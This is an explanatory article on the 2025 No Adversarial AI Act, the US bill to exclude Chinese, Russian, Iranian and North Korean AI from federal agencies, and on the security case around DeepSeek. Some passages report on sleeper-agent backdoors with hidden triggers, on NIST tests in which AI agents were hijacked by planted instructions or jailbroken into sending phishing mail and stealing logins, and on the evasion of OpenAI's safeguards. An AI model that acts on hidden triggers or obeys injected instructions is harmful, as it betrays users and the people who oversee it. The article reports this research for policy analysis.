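# The No Adversarial AI Act: the 2025 US bill on foreign-adversary AI in federal agencies

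## Where the bill came from and who proposed it

The No Adversarial AI Act is a bill in the US Congress meant to keep Chinese, Russian, Iranian and North Korean artificial intelligence out of federal agencies. The Federal Acquisition Security Council, an interagency body, would list AI from those countries, and agencies would have to consider excluding and removing anything listed. Six members of Congress, three from each party, introduced the bill on 25 June 2025 in two matching texts: the U.S. House of Representatives' *No Adversarial AI Act* (2025), H.R. 4142, and the U.S. Senate's *No Adversarial AI Act*, S. 2177. By October 2026, neither chamber had passed it.

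The sponsors call the bill a ban, but its text may not amount to one. It is also unclear how much the bill would still add, because other measures have since barred the best-known Chinese model from much of the government.

### How an AI model gets into an agency

An AI model can reach a federal office in several ways, and only some of them leave a purchase record. The agency can pay a vendor for a chatbot subscription or for a connection that lets its own software send requests to a model. It can also buy another product, such as a document-search tool or a translation service, from a contractor who built it on a model that the agency didn't choose and may not be able to name. Employees can also open a public chatbot in a browser, and the agency's engineers can download a model from the internet, in both cases without payment or a contract to review.

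On 7 May 2025, the month before the No Adversarial AI Act appeared, Senators Bill Cassidy and Jacky Rosen proposed to stop federal contractors from using DeepSeek, the Chinese model that prompted most of this legislation, to fulfill government contracts, according to *Cassidy, Rosen Introduce Legislation to Protect Sensitive Federal Data from DeepSeek* (2025), from Cassidy's office. Federal employees' use of free AI tools is harder to measure. The Record's *Bipartisan bill seeks to ban federal agencies from using DeepSeek, AI tools* reports that at least one Department of Agriculture employee tried to open DeepSeek at work and found it blocked. Nobody knew how much AI of this kind federal offices were using when the bill appeared, according to an Associated Press story that SecurityWeek ran as *Bipartisan Bill Aims to Block Chinese AI From Federal Agencies*.

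Where the model runs matters as much as how the user obtained it. A hosted service runs on its provider's computers, so everything the user types or uploads is sent there. What happens to that data then depends on the provider's policies and the law that binds the provider. The provider can also change the model at any time without the user noticing.

Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, the numbers set during training, then run the model on their own machines and adapt it. An agency could run such a model on a server with no internet connection, and the developer would receive no prompts, no documents and no record that the agency was using it.

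Running a model in-house does not remove whatever its developer trained into it. Jack Clark, co-founder and head of policy at the American AI company Anthropic, explained this problem to Congress on the day the bill was introduced. Anthropic's research had shown that a developer can build a "sleeper agent", a model that behaves normally until a trigger word or phrase makes it do something else, such as write insecure code. Clark estimated that checking one model for this would take an Anthropic team a month. The research did not show that any Chinese company had built such a model.

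DeepSeek offers a website and an app that run on its own servers. In January 2025 it also published the weights of its R1 model, which Microsoft and Amazon soon offered to customers from their own data centers. People can therefore use DeepSeek through the company's own service, an American cloud company, or a copy on a government server, but only the first routinely sends their data to China.

### From DeepSeek's release to the June hearing

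The idea of a government list of adversary AI predates DeepSeek's fame. Tampa Free Press' *Florida Senators Rubio And Scott Intro Bill To Combat AI Threats* describes the Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions Act, which Marco Rubio, then a senator, introduced with Rick Scott and John Barrasso. The act would have had a Commerce Department official compile the list with the Federal Acquisition Security Council. It was broader than the 2025 bill, as it also covered Cuba, Venezuela and Syria and gave government contractors two years to divest from listed products.

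Supporters of that proposal had no famous product to cite as an example. DeepSeek provided one in January 2025, when it released a model that was competitive with those of American firms such as OpenAI and Meta and said it had spent a fraction of what they spend. The release alarmed policymakers and investors, according to *House lawmakers push to ban AI app DeepSeek from US government devices*, an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. Several federal agencies and states told their employees not to use DeepSeek, each acting separately on its own authority, which left a patchwork of rules.

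In the House, a special committee on US competition with China's ruling party, usually called the Select Committee on China, handled the matter. Speaker Johnson's office (2025) announced in February that the committee would continue through the 119th Congress under its chairman, John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican. The committee can investigate and make recommendations, but it cannot take up bills. In April 2025, Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, then the committee's senior Democrat, published an investigation of DeepSeek as a security risk. The Tribune's *US lawmakers unveil Bipartisan 'No Adversarial AI Act' to block Chinese-Controlled AI* links the bill to that report, which recommended that Congress ban federal procurement of Chinese AI models.

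The committee announced the bill at a hearing on 25 June, two days after Reuters reported that US officials had accused DeepSeek of helping China's military and passing user information to the Chinese government. The bill played only a small part in the hearing, according to the transcript, published as the House Select Committee on China's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025). Moolenaar's opening statement promoted a different measure, the Chip Security Act, and members spent much of their time on chips, electricity supply, jobs and superintelligence. Krishnamoorthi brought up the new bill, saying it would "prohibit the Federal Government from using Chinese and Russian AI models".

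Krishnamoorthi returned to the bill when questioning Clark, one of three witnesses. He showed a screenshot of DeepSeek's privacy policy, in which the company says it stores collected information on servers in China, and asked whether Clark agreed that the government should not hand its data to Beijing. "That sounds eminently sensible," Clark answered, adding that Anthropic would want to read the details. This is thin support for the bill, because Clark was agreeing with a proposition about data before reading the bill, and Anthropic competes with DeepSeek. In the same testimony, Clark urged the government to speed up its use of AI across federal agencies, a market in which Anthropic sells.

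### The sponsors and their stated aims

The House record lists Moolenaar as sponsor and Krishnamoorthi, Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, as cosponsors. The House sent the bill to its Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. In the Senate, the sponsors were Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, and Gary Peters of Michigan, the senior Democrat on the Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. Scott had earlier backed the Rubio bill, and LaHood had backed a bill against DeepSeek in February.

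Senator Scott said there was "clear evidence" that China could get at Americans' data through AI systems and that it was "absolutely insane" for federal agencies to use them, according to a statement quoted in *Bipartisan Bill Seeks to Ban Government Use of Foreign Adversary AI Tools* (Jamison, 2025). Peters warned of AI that "could compromise our national security or put Americans' personal data at risk", and stressed that the bill left room for research and evaluation. Congressman Krishnamoorthi told reporters that adversary AI systems "simply do not belong on government devices".

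Moolenaar's argument extended beyond data. In a statement reported by The Washington Times (2025), the chairman said federal systems must not run on "tools built to serve authoritarian interests". Clark had made a similar argument to the committee, saying that AI built in authoritarian countries will carry authoritarianism in it whatever its builders personally prefer.

These two reasons cover different products. If the concern is that data flows to China, it applies to the hosted service but mostly not to a copy of the weights on an American server. If the concern is who made the model and what they may have trained into it, it applies to the copy too. The sponsors used both arguments without distinguishing them, and the press followed them in simply calling the bill a ban. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, wrongly reported that agencies would need approval from Congress and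 the White House budget office before using such AI. The bill requires only written notice to them, as the law firm Akin's *U.S. Lawmakers Introduce No Adversarial AI Act* (2025) explained.

### The bans it follows

Washington had shut particular foreign products out of its own systems several times before, by somewhat different legal means.

Kaspersky Lab is a Russian antivirus company. Antivirus software can read nearly every file on a computer and constantly receives updates from its maker, so US officials feared that Russian intelligence could exploit Kaspersky's products. In September 2017 the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to find these products on their networks and to start removing them 90 days after the order. Congress then included a ban in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for 2018, the annual defense policy law. From October 2018 no part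 of the federal government could use the company's hardware, software or services, either directly or through others working on its behalf.

Section 889 of the next year's defense law, the 2019 NDAA, restricts Chinese telecommunications equipment from Huawei, ZTE, and three makers of radios and surveillance cameras. Since August 2019, agencies may not buy equipment or services that rely on these companies' products as a substantial or essential component. Since August 2020, they also may not sign contracts with firms that use such equipment themselves, even if the government never uses it. The second restriction made section 889 the most demanding of these bans, because a company that wanted federal work had to check its own offices for equipment from these companies.

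Congress banned TikTok, the video app owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, from government devices. A spending law of December 2022 required the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agency spending and management, to have the app removed. In February 2023 OMB gave agencies 30 days to do it. The law also covers any successor app from ByteDance and makes exceptions for law enforcement, national security work and security research.

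In February 2025, LaHood and Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, introduced the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act, modeled on the ban on TikTok on government devices. It would have barred federal employees from using DeepSeek, or any other AI application from its parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, on government-owned electronics. It too had exceptions for national security and research. The bill never left the House Oversight Committee, which received the No Adversarial AI Act four months later.

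All of these measures name a company or a product. The No Adversarial AI Act names countries and leaves the Council to identify the products, so Congress would not need to pass a new law for each new Chinese model. This is an advantage because the leading model changes every few months. But it also gives the Council a harder job than anyone had with Kaspersky or TikTok, because antivirus software and a video app stop being useful without the company behind them. An open-weight model keeps working without its developer, and other people can alter it and pass it on under another name.

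### Export controls and government use

In mid-2025, most of Congress's work on Chinese AI concerned exports of advanced chips to China rather than federal agencies' use of Chinese AI. The United States had restricted these exports since 2022 because training and running powerful models takes enormous amounts of computing. Smugglers still got chips into China. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, another witness at the June hearing, cited an estimate of about 100,000 advanced AI chips, worth some $2 billion, smuggled in the year before. The Trump administration had also just dropped the "AI diffusion rule", a Biden-era plan to cap chip exports to much of the world, and had not settled on a replacement.

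The bill's House sponsors also backed measures to protect American chips and AI. The Chip Security Act, which Moolenaar promoted at the hearing, would require a way to verify where advanced chips are and make chipmakers report suspected diversion. *Gottheimer, Bipartisan Colleagues Introduce Legislation to Defend American AI Innovation* (2025), from Representative Josh Gottheimer's office, announced on 12 June that Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi and LaHood had joined Gottheimer on a bill directing the National Security Agency to write a security playbook for protecting American AI. Two days after the hearing, Moolenaar sent the Commerce Department an eight-part plan, set out in the House Select Committee on China's *The U.S. Must Win the AI Race* (2025). Its proposals included keeping no more than 49 percent of advanced US computing capacity overseas and having companies train all frontier models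 inside the United States. The plan did not address which models federal agencies run.

The No Adversarial AI Act would limit what AI the US government can acquire, while export controls limit what China can obtain. Even a perfect chip embargo would leave DeepSeek's existing models available for any federal office to download. The bill would slow DeepSeek down only by denying it federal customers, and private companies and the public could still use its models. In early 2025, Senator Josh Hawley had proposed a far broader ban on importing AI technology from China and exporting it there, which would have applied well beyond the federal government.

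Beall told the committee that when an American company publishes the weights of a powerful model, Chinese developers can download them and run the model on chips they already have, which undercuts the chip controls. Federal employees can download a Chinese model in the same way, with no seller to sanction and no purchase for a contracting officer to refuse.

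## What the bill's text would require

The No Adversarial AI Act is a few pages long. In the U.S. Senate text, section 1 names the bill, section 2 creates a list of foreign AI, and section 3 sets out what agencies must do about that AI.

### The list and its deadlines

Within 60 days of enactment, the Federal Acquisition Security Council would have to list "any artificial intelligence that is produced or developed by a foreign adversary". The head of each executive agency would have to review the listed AI within 90 days of enactment, and OMB would have to put the list on a public website within 180 days of enactment. The Council would also have to update the list at least every 180 days.

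The Council would have 60 days to compile the list, which is a short time for one this broad. The bill takes its definition of AI from a 2020 law, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions. A Chinese security camera that recognizes faces would probably count, and so would a drone that steers itself around obstacles. The Council would list products based only on their origin, without having to find that they are dangerous or that any agency uses them.

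Origin is also the only ground for removing a product from the list. The owner must certify to the Council that no foreign adversary produced or developed the AI, and send supporting information. If the Council reviews this and agrees, it certifies the same thing and may then remove the product. A Chinese developer could not get its model delisted by fixing a security flaw, moving its servers to the United States or passing a government test. An American cloud company that hosts the model could not apply, because it is not the owner. The bill sets no deadline for the Council's answer and provides no appeal.

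### The four exceptions

An agency head may approve an exception if using the AI is necessary for one of four purposes:

- scientifically valid research
- evaluation, training, testing or analysis
- counterterrorism or counterintelligence
- avoiding jeopardy to "mission critical functions"

The agency head makes this decision alone and only has to give written notice to OMB, the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, and the House Oversight and Government Reform Committee.

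The fourth exception could be very broad because the bill does not define "mission critical". An agency that had built its benefits processing around a Chinese model, for example, could plausibly invoke the exception. Exceptions also have no expiry date, so an agency head could approve one and never revisit it.

### Whether the bill is a ban

Section 3 requires agency heads to "review and consider for exclusion and removal" foreign adversary AI. It prohibits nothing outright, although its heading is "Prohibition on acquiring and use of foreign adversary AI". An agency head who read the list, discussed DeepSeek with the Council and decided to keep using it would arguably have complied.

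There is a case for a stricter reading, since Congress would have little reason to set out four permitted purposes if agencies could use listed AI for any purpose. A court might also consider the heading. However, the exceptions apply to "the determinations under subsection (a)", which most naturally means an agency's own decisions to exclude or remove a product. On this reading, an agency head needs an exception only after making such a decision. An agency head who decides to keep a product has nothing to report to OMB or Congress, so keeping it would take less paperwork than making an exception for it.

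The law that governs the Council, the U.S. Code's *Functions and authorities*, includes the line "Executive agencies shall comply with exclusion and removal orders". The No Adversarial AI Act contains no line that firm about its list.

The duty to review overlaps with existing law. The U.S. Code's *Requirements for executive agencies* already makes agency heads responsible for assessing the supply-chain risk of technology they acquire and use, and for avoiding, mitigating, accepting or transferring that risk. The bill would add a public list of adversary AI, a date and an instruction to consider one particular power. This could still change what agencies do, because few agency heads would want to explain to a congressional committee why they had kept using a listed product. But the agency would be responding to political pressure, and a later agency head who felt less of it could decide differently.

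### How section 4713 works

The bill tells agency heads to use "at a minimum" the authorities in section 4713 when they consider exclusion and removal. This section is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and the U.S. Code's *Authorities relating to mitigating supply chain risks* sets out the procedure:

1. The agency's chief acquisition officer and chief information officer jointly recommend action because they see a significant supply-chain risk in a purchase.
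2. The agency notifies the supplier, explains its reasons as far as security allows, and gives the supplier 30 days to object.
3. The agency head considers any objection and consults the chief information security officer. To go ahead, the agency head must find in writing that using the power is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. The finding must also specify whether it covers one purchase or a class of purchases.
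4. The agency head notifies congressional committees and leaders, with a summary of the reasons.

In cases of urgent national security interest, the agency head can act first and complete the notices afterward. Agency heads must review their decisions every year.

The statute defines supply-chain risk to include the risk that someone will sabotage a product, extract data from it or otherwise manipulate it to spy on or disrupt its use. A chatbot that sends government documents to servers in China fits this definition. If an agency excludes a supplier, the supplier has 60 days to petition the federal appeals court in Washington, and no other court may review the exclusion.

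In September 2026, the D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's use of section 4713 to exclude Anthropic after the company refused to drop contract terms against using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or domestic surveillance (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). The majority decided that a supply-chain risk requires no hostile motive, according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade group that had backed Anthropic in court. Section 4713 can therefore reach an American company with no ties to a foreign adversary. The ruling may not last, because Anthropic asked the full court in October to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects it to agree.

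If section 4713 reaches that far, agencies can already use it against DeepSeek. Covert data collection by a Chinese company would be a typical target even under the dissenting judge's narrower reading, which limited the statute to deceptive and subversive acts. But agencies have rarely used the power. Before the Anthropic case, Lawfare, a site on law and national security, found only one publicly reported use of it or of a similar power in defense procurement law, in September 2025. Requiring agencies to consider section 4713 by a fixed date might therefore have some effect.

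### Where section 4713 falls short

Section 4713 is a poor match for the bill. It does not authorize an agency to act against a supplier "based solely on the fact of foreign ownership", whereas the bill's list is based only on origin. An agency would therefore need evidence of a risk beyond a product's presence on the list. DeepSeek's privacy policy, which discloses that its servers are in China, would provide some. Evidence would be harder to find against a Russian-made translation program that runs offline and has no known flaw.

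The section also lets agencies exclude suppliers during a procurement, but it does not provide for removing software from government computers. An agency can reject a supplier that fails security qualifications or scores too low in an evaluation of supply-chain risk, find that a supplier is not a responsible one, or keep a supplier out of a subcontract.

Removal orders come from another part of the 2018 law. The Council recommends an order, and the secretary of homeland security can then issue it for civilian agencies. The secretary of defense and the director of national intelligence can do the same for their own parts of the government. Agencies must obey these orders, which can name a product as well as a supplier. The No Adversarial AI Act does not direct the Council to recommend any removal orders, though the Council still could. The ownership limit applies to these orders too.

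The bill provides no way to force an unwilling agency to remove AI it already uses, though agencies could still choose to do so. After excluding Anthropic, the Pentagon canceled its contracts with the company and began removing Claude from its systems, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Several agencies had also told staff not to use DeepSeek before the bill existed.

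Section 4713 applies only to procurement, so it does not cover an employee who opens a free chatbot in a browser or an engineer who downloads a model. Agencies would have to handle both cases with their own computer rules. The authority under section 4713 expires at the end of 2033, and the bill would not extend it.

### Gaps in the drafting

The bill's two main provisions cover different AI. The list covers AI that a "foreign adversary" produced or developed, and the bill defines a foreign adversary as a country. Under a literal reading, the list would include only AI made by the Chinese, Russian, Iranian and North Korean states. It would leave out the product that prompted the bill, because DeepSeek is a company. The agencies' duty applies to AI "provided by a covered foreign adversary entity". The bill's definition of "foreign adversary entity" includes companies, but the bill doesn't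 define "covered", so it is unclear whether the word is left over from an earlier draft or meant to narrow the duty.

Another drafting error may make the list workable. The definitions apply only to "this section", meaning section 3, but the list is in section 2. The Council would therefore have no definition of "foreign adversary" to follow when it drew up the list, and could reasonably include companies based in the four countries, as the sponsors plainly intended. But a company that wanted to stay off the list could argue that the phrase should have the same meaning throughout such a short bill.

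Krishnamoorthi redrafted the text in August 2025 as an amendment to the House's annual defense bill. The redraft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–8* (2025), drops the word "covered" and applies the definitions to the whole text. It also requires agencies to repeat their review every 180 days. The original requires only one review, by day 90, so agencies would not clearly have to conduct another if the Council added a model in a later update.

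However, the redraft made the problem with the list worse by extending the definitions. "Foreign adversary" still means a country, and the Council now has to use that meaning when it compiles the list. The redraft also keeps "review and consider", which suggests that the phrase was deliberate.

The deadlines also come in an odd order, because agencies must finish their reviews 90 days before OMB has to publish the list. Agencies could still see the list before then, since the Council can share it privately and an OMB official chairs the Council, but companies might not. If the Council and OMB both used all the time allowed, a developer could be on the list for 120 days without knowing it or having any reason to apply for delisting. Contractors would have no list to check their own products against while agencies were deciding what to exclude. A supplier that an agency planned to exclude under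 section 4713 would at least get notice under that section.

### Counting foreign ownership

A company based outside the four countries also counts as a foreign adversary entity if people or companies from those countries own at least 20 percent of it, directly or indirectly, or if it is under their direction or control.

The bill adds together the stakes of different investors from adversary countries. If one Chinese investor holds 12 percent of an American AI company and another holds 9 percent, the total is 21 percent and the company qualifies, even if the investors have no connection to each other. If the stakes are 12 and 7 percent, the total is 19 percent and the company does not qualify unless someone from an adversary country directs or controls it in another way. Trading in a public company's shares could move it above or below the threshold without any action by the company.

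Indirect stakes are harder to assess because the bill gives no method for counting them. Suppose a Chinese company owns half of a Singapore fund, and the fund owns 30 percent of an American startup. Multiplying the two stakes gives the Chinese company 15 percent of the startup, which is below the bill's ownership threshold, but counting the fund's whole stake as Chinese gives 30 percent, which is above it. The bill does not require companies to disclose their investors, so an agency might not have the figures for either calculation.

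The ownership rule is also in section 3, with the other definitions. It helps identify which suppliers agencies must consider, but it doesn't clearly put a company's AI on the Council's list.

### Three test cases

DeepSeek's own hosted service is the easiest case, because DeepSeek developed the model, provides the service and has its headquarters in China. If the Council reads "foreign adversary" to include Chinese companies, it would list the model, and agencies would have to consider excluding it. An agency could use section 4713 to refuse DeepSeek a contract, citing the data that goes to China. But excluding the supplier would not stop employees from opening the free website, and the bill doesn't specifically require agencies to block it.

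If an American company such as Microsoft or Amazon hosts DeepSeek's weights on its cloud, the Council could still list the model because DeepSeek developed it. But the agencies' duty applies to AI "provided by" a foreign adversary entity. Whether it covers this arrangement depends on the meaning of "provided," which the bill does not define. One could argue that DeepSeek provided the model when it published the weights, or equally that the provider is the company that signs the contract and runs the computers.

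Section 4713 doesn't help much here, because it works by excluding suppliers. An agency is unlikely to exclude Microsoft over one model in its catalog. It could tell Microsoft not to use DeepSeek as a subcontractor, but a developer may not count as a subcontractor when anyone can download its weights. The agency can already choose another model from the same catalog.

In March 2026 the American company Anysphere launched Composer 2, a model that writes and edits code, for its programming tool Cursor. Users soon spotted references to Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and pressed Anysphere for an explanation. The company then confirmed that it had built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026).

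According to the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the team compared possible base models on several qualities, including coding knowledge, and chose Kimi K2.5, which has about a trillion parameters. They trained it further on a large body of data, mostly code. They then used reinforcement learning, which adjusted all of the model's parameters by rewarding good solutions to realistic programming tasks. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, told users that only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model went into the Chinese base.

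The bill does not make clear whether Composer 2, which Anysphere built on the Chinese model Kimi, counts as produced or developed by a foreign adversary. It sets a 20 percent threshold for a company's shares but none for how much of a model comes from a foreign adversary. The Council could list Kimi and treat Composer 2 as a separate American product, or it could decide that a model with a Chinese base is partly Chinese however much training follows. If it listed Composer 2, Anysphere could apply for delisting, and the Council would have to decide the same question again, with no more guidance from the text.

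Even a listing might not trigger the agencies' duty, since the provider, Cursor's maker Anysphere, is American. Moonshot called its relationship with Cursor an "authorized commercial partnership" and said Cursor used Kimi through the hosting company Fireworks AI, in a statement quoted by Willison (2026), a software developer's blog. Such a partnership does not by itself put Anysphere under Moonshot's direction or control. Unless Chinese investors own at least a fifth of Anysphere, an agency could reasonably conclude that Composer 2 falls outside section 3.

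Moolenaar, the bill's sponsor, considers such products a danger. In April 2026 he and Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Committee on Homeland Security, opened an investigation into Anysphere and Airbnb over their use of Chinese models. *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026), from the House Select Committee on China, quotes their warning that software across the economy, government and defense industry could come to depend on these models. Anysphere, which makes Cursor, has since kept the same base for its next model, Composer 2.5, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

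### Enforcement, money and contractors

The bill has no penalties, so an agency head who missed the 90-day deadline would face no fine or loss of budget. It also gives no outside party a specific right to sue. Agencies would not have to report what their reviews found. Congress would learn of exceptions and any use of section 4713, but not of listed products that an agency had considered and kept.

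The bill also provides no money or staff. The Council would have to use its existing resources to identify AI from four countries, trace the origins of models that other developers have altered, judge requests for delisting and update the list at least twice a year.

The bill would place no express duties on contractors. They would not have to stop using listed AI in their own offices, as section 889 requires with Huawei equipment, or certify that their products contain none. An agency could write such terms into a contract, or use section 4713 to keep a particular company out of a subcontract, but it would first need to know which model was inside the product. Cursor's customers learned which model was inside Composer 2 because some of them noticed Kimi's name. The bill would not require a company in Cursor's position to tell a federal buyer.

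## The security case for the bill and the objections to it

Supporters of the bill cite five risks: Chinese AI could send data to the Chinese state, give censored or slanted answers, have security flaws or hidden behavior, and help China's military, and using it could reward the copying of American models. The bill covers four countries, but almost all the public evidence concerns China, and much of it concerns DeepSeek alone.

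### Data reaching the Chinese state

In their April 2025 report on DeepSeek, Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi wrote that the company's app collects users' chat histories, details of their devices and the way they type, and sends this data to China. Chinese law can compel companies there to share data with the authorities. The two congressmen also cited researchers at Feroot Security, who found code in DeepSeek's web login page linking it to China Mobile, a state-owned telecommunications operator that the Pentagon lists as a Chinese military company.

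This evidence shows how the Chinese government could get the data, but not that it has done so. Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi acknowledged that the extent of the transmission was unconfirmed. China's foreign ministry said in February 2025 that Beijing had never required companies to collect or store data illegally, and never would. That statement does not address the main worry, which is what Chinese law allows the state to demand.

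An agency can reasonably refuse to send documents to a server that a foreign government can legally search, even without proof of a leak. The risk of such a search is the best supported of the five, but it applies only to the hosted service, not to a copy of the weights on an American server.

### Censored or slanted answers

The April 2025 report also cited a finding that DeepSeek's chatbot altered or suppressed its answers on politically sensitive topics 85 percent of the time. Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi attributed this to an automatic filter that removes answers before the user sees them and to bias in the model itself. Someone running a downloaded copy can avoid the filter, which is part of the hosted service, but would still get the bias because it is in the model's weights.

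The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency, tested for this bias. Its *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (September 2025) compared three DeepSeek models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. The DeepSeek models produced four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reports that this result came from a set of politically sensitive questions.

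How much a model's bias matters depends on what an agency uses it for. A biased model could mislead an analyst who uses it to summarize news about Taiwan, but it would probably do little harm if it only sorted benefit forms.

### Weak security and hidden behavior

NIST found a larger gap in security. It tested the models as agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, and tried to divert them with malicious instructions. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow these instructions than agents based on leading American models. In these simulated tests, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

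NIST also tested jailbreaking, which means getting a model to answer requests it should refuse. With one common technique, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Jailbreaking mostly matters to an agency if its own users want to misuse the model. Hijacking is the greater danger, because an outsider could hide instructions in an email or web page that the agency's AI reads.

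Both weaknesses come largely from the model, so a downloaded copy would have them too. An agency could reduce the danger by adding filters and limiting what the agent can do. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the results showed that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted", but NIST's tests covered only one Chinese developer. The results are also more than a year old.

In November 2025, the American security company CrowdStrike published research on whether political bias could affect the code written by DeepSeek's R1 model. It gave the model programming tasks and added politically sensitive details to some of the prompts. Without such details, about 19 percent of the answers contained severe security flaws. The figure rose to about 27 percent when the prompt described an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike ran the model's weights itself, so using a local copy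 would not avoid the problem.

The researchers suggested that the flaws could be an unintended side effect of training the model to follow Chinese political rules. They did not conclude that DeepSeek had sabotaged it. The 19 percent may matter as much to an agency as the increase, because it means someone has to check the code the model writes even when the task has nothing to do with politics.

A deliberately hidden trigger, like the ones in Anthropic's sleeper-agent research, would be harder to find and would work in both a hosted service and a downloaded copy. Neither the NIST results nor CrowdStrike's study showed that DeepSeek had trained one into its models. The Department of Homeland Security cited data sent to China and potential malware when it banned DeepSeek from civilian agencies, according to CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (2026).

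### Support for China's military

The House Select Committee on China alleged in *The Select* (2025) that Chinese military research institutes had used DeepSeek's tools to generate code, write in foreign languages and develop models that could help with cyberwarfare and surveillance. In December 2025 Moolenaar, Garbarino and another House chairman asked the Pentagon to list DeepSeek as a Chinese military company.

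Military use does not by itself prove that the developer cooperated, since anyone can download an open-weight model. Researchers linked to China's military have also built on Llama, the American company Meta's model. Evidence that DeepSeek had worked directly with the military would be more serious. In June 2025, an unnamed senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had done so, but did not publish any evidence.

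The link to federal purchasing is also weak. An agency that pays for DeepSeek's hosted service funds a company that may be helping China's military, but downloading the model's weights gives the company no money. Wider use might still help it find other customers.

### Capabilities copied from American models

Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, is common and often legitimate, but OpenAI's terms forbid customers from using its models' outputs to build competing models. In April 2025, Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi judged it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had copied American models this way. They relied heavily on OpenAI, which told them that DeepSeek employees had evaded its safeguards to collect its models' reasoning.

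OpenAI competes with DeepSeek, and Gizmodo's *U.S. House Panel Says China's DeepSeek AI Is a Profound Threat* pointed out the irony of the complaint, since OpenAI had itself taken content from across the web without permission. When *Nature* published DeepSeek's paper on R1 in September 2025, DeepSeek denied that R1 had learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the web pages used to train the underlying model could include text written by other AI systems.

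On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) made a broader accusation in an advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), the agencies accused these companies of extracting billions of tokens, or pieces of text, from American models since 2024, and thought the Chinese government was probably aware of it. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the agencies called distillation the "critical core" of how the companies develop models.

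The advisory makes the accusation much harder to dismiss as one competitor's complaint. Copying gives the government a reason not to reward the developer, whether an agency would use the hosted service or the weights. But it does not show that agency data is at risk, because whether a model was copied does not determine whether it is secure.

### The November 2026 joint report

On 20 November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee published *Beijing's AI Playbook*, the result of the investigation that Moolenaar and Garbarino began in April. Their staff obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, received classified briefings, and met AI developers, federal agencies and academics.

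The committees reached five main findings:

- American companies widely use Chinese open-weight models, but much of this use is hard to track.
- Companies choose them for their price, adaptability and near-frontier performance, and the United States has no competitive open-weight alternative.
- Much of China's apparent progress comes from capabilities taken from American models.
- China deliberately uses open-weight models to make other countries dependent on its technology.
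- The risks grow as the models improve, and ordinary tests may miss differences in their behavior and security.

IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb uses customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on American servers, and that one of them helps handle about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost it at least $5,000 to run, and estimated that replacing one model could take six months. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) notes that the committees did not accuse Airbnb, DoorDash or Cursor of breaking the law.

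These cases show that businesses can come to depend on Chinese models, but not how much federal agencies use them. Some of the other evidence concerns cyberattacks, which a federal purchasing rule could not prevent because criminals could still download the models. The committees warned that Zhipu, a Chinese company also called Z.AI, had released a model with strong cyberattack abilities, and that an attacker had used a tool powered by a DeepSeek model against South Korean financial institutions.

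The report contains 12 recommendations, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). They include systematically evaluating Chinese models, setting a standard for tracing a model's origin, and creating an AI bill of materials, which would list the AI components in a product. The committees also want an American open-weight initiative and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure functions. The ban on contract work goes further than the No Adversarial AI Act, which places no direct duties on contractors.

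### Local copies and testing

Supporters of open-weight models argue that users can protect their data by running a model themselves. An open letter published by Microsoft (2026) makes this case for open-weight models in general, saying they let organizations control their data and evaluate and adapt the models. IANS reports that the House committees partly agree, accepting that user data is much less likely to go directly to China when a company runs the model in the United States.

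Moolenaar and Garbarino reply that a company that adopts a model also brings in the priorities and assumptions of the people who trained it. NIST and CrowdStrike found weaknesses that moving the model to another server would not fix, which gives this argument some support. But agencies can test for these weaknesses, which raises the question of why the bill judges models by their country of origin.

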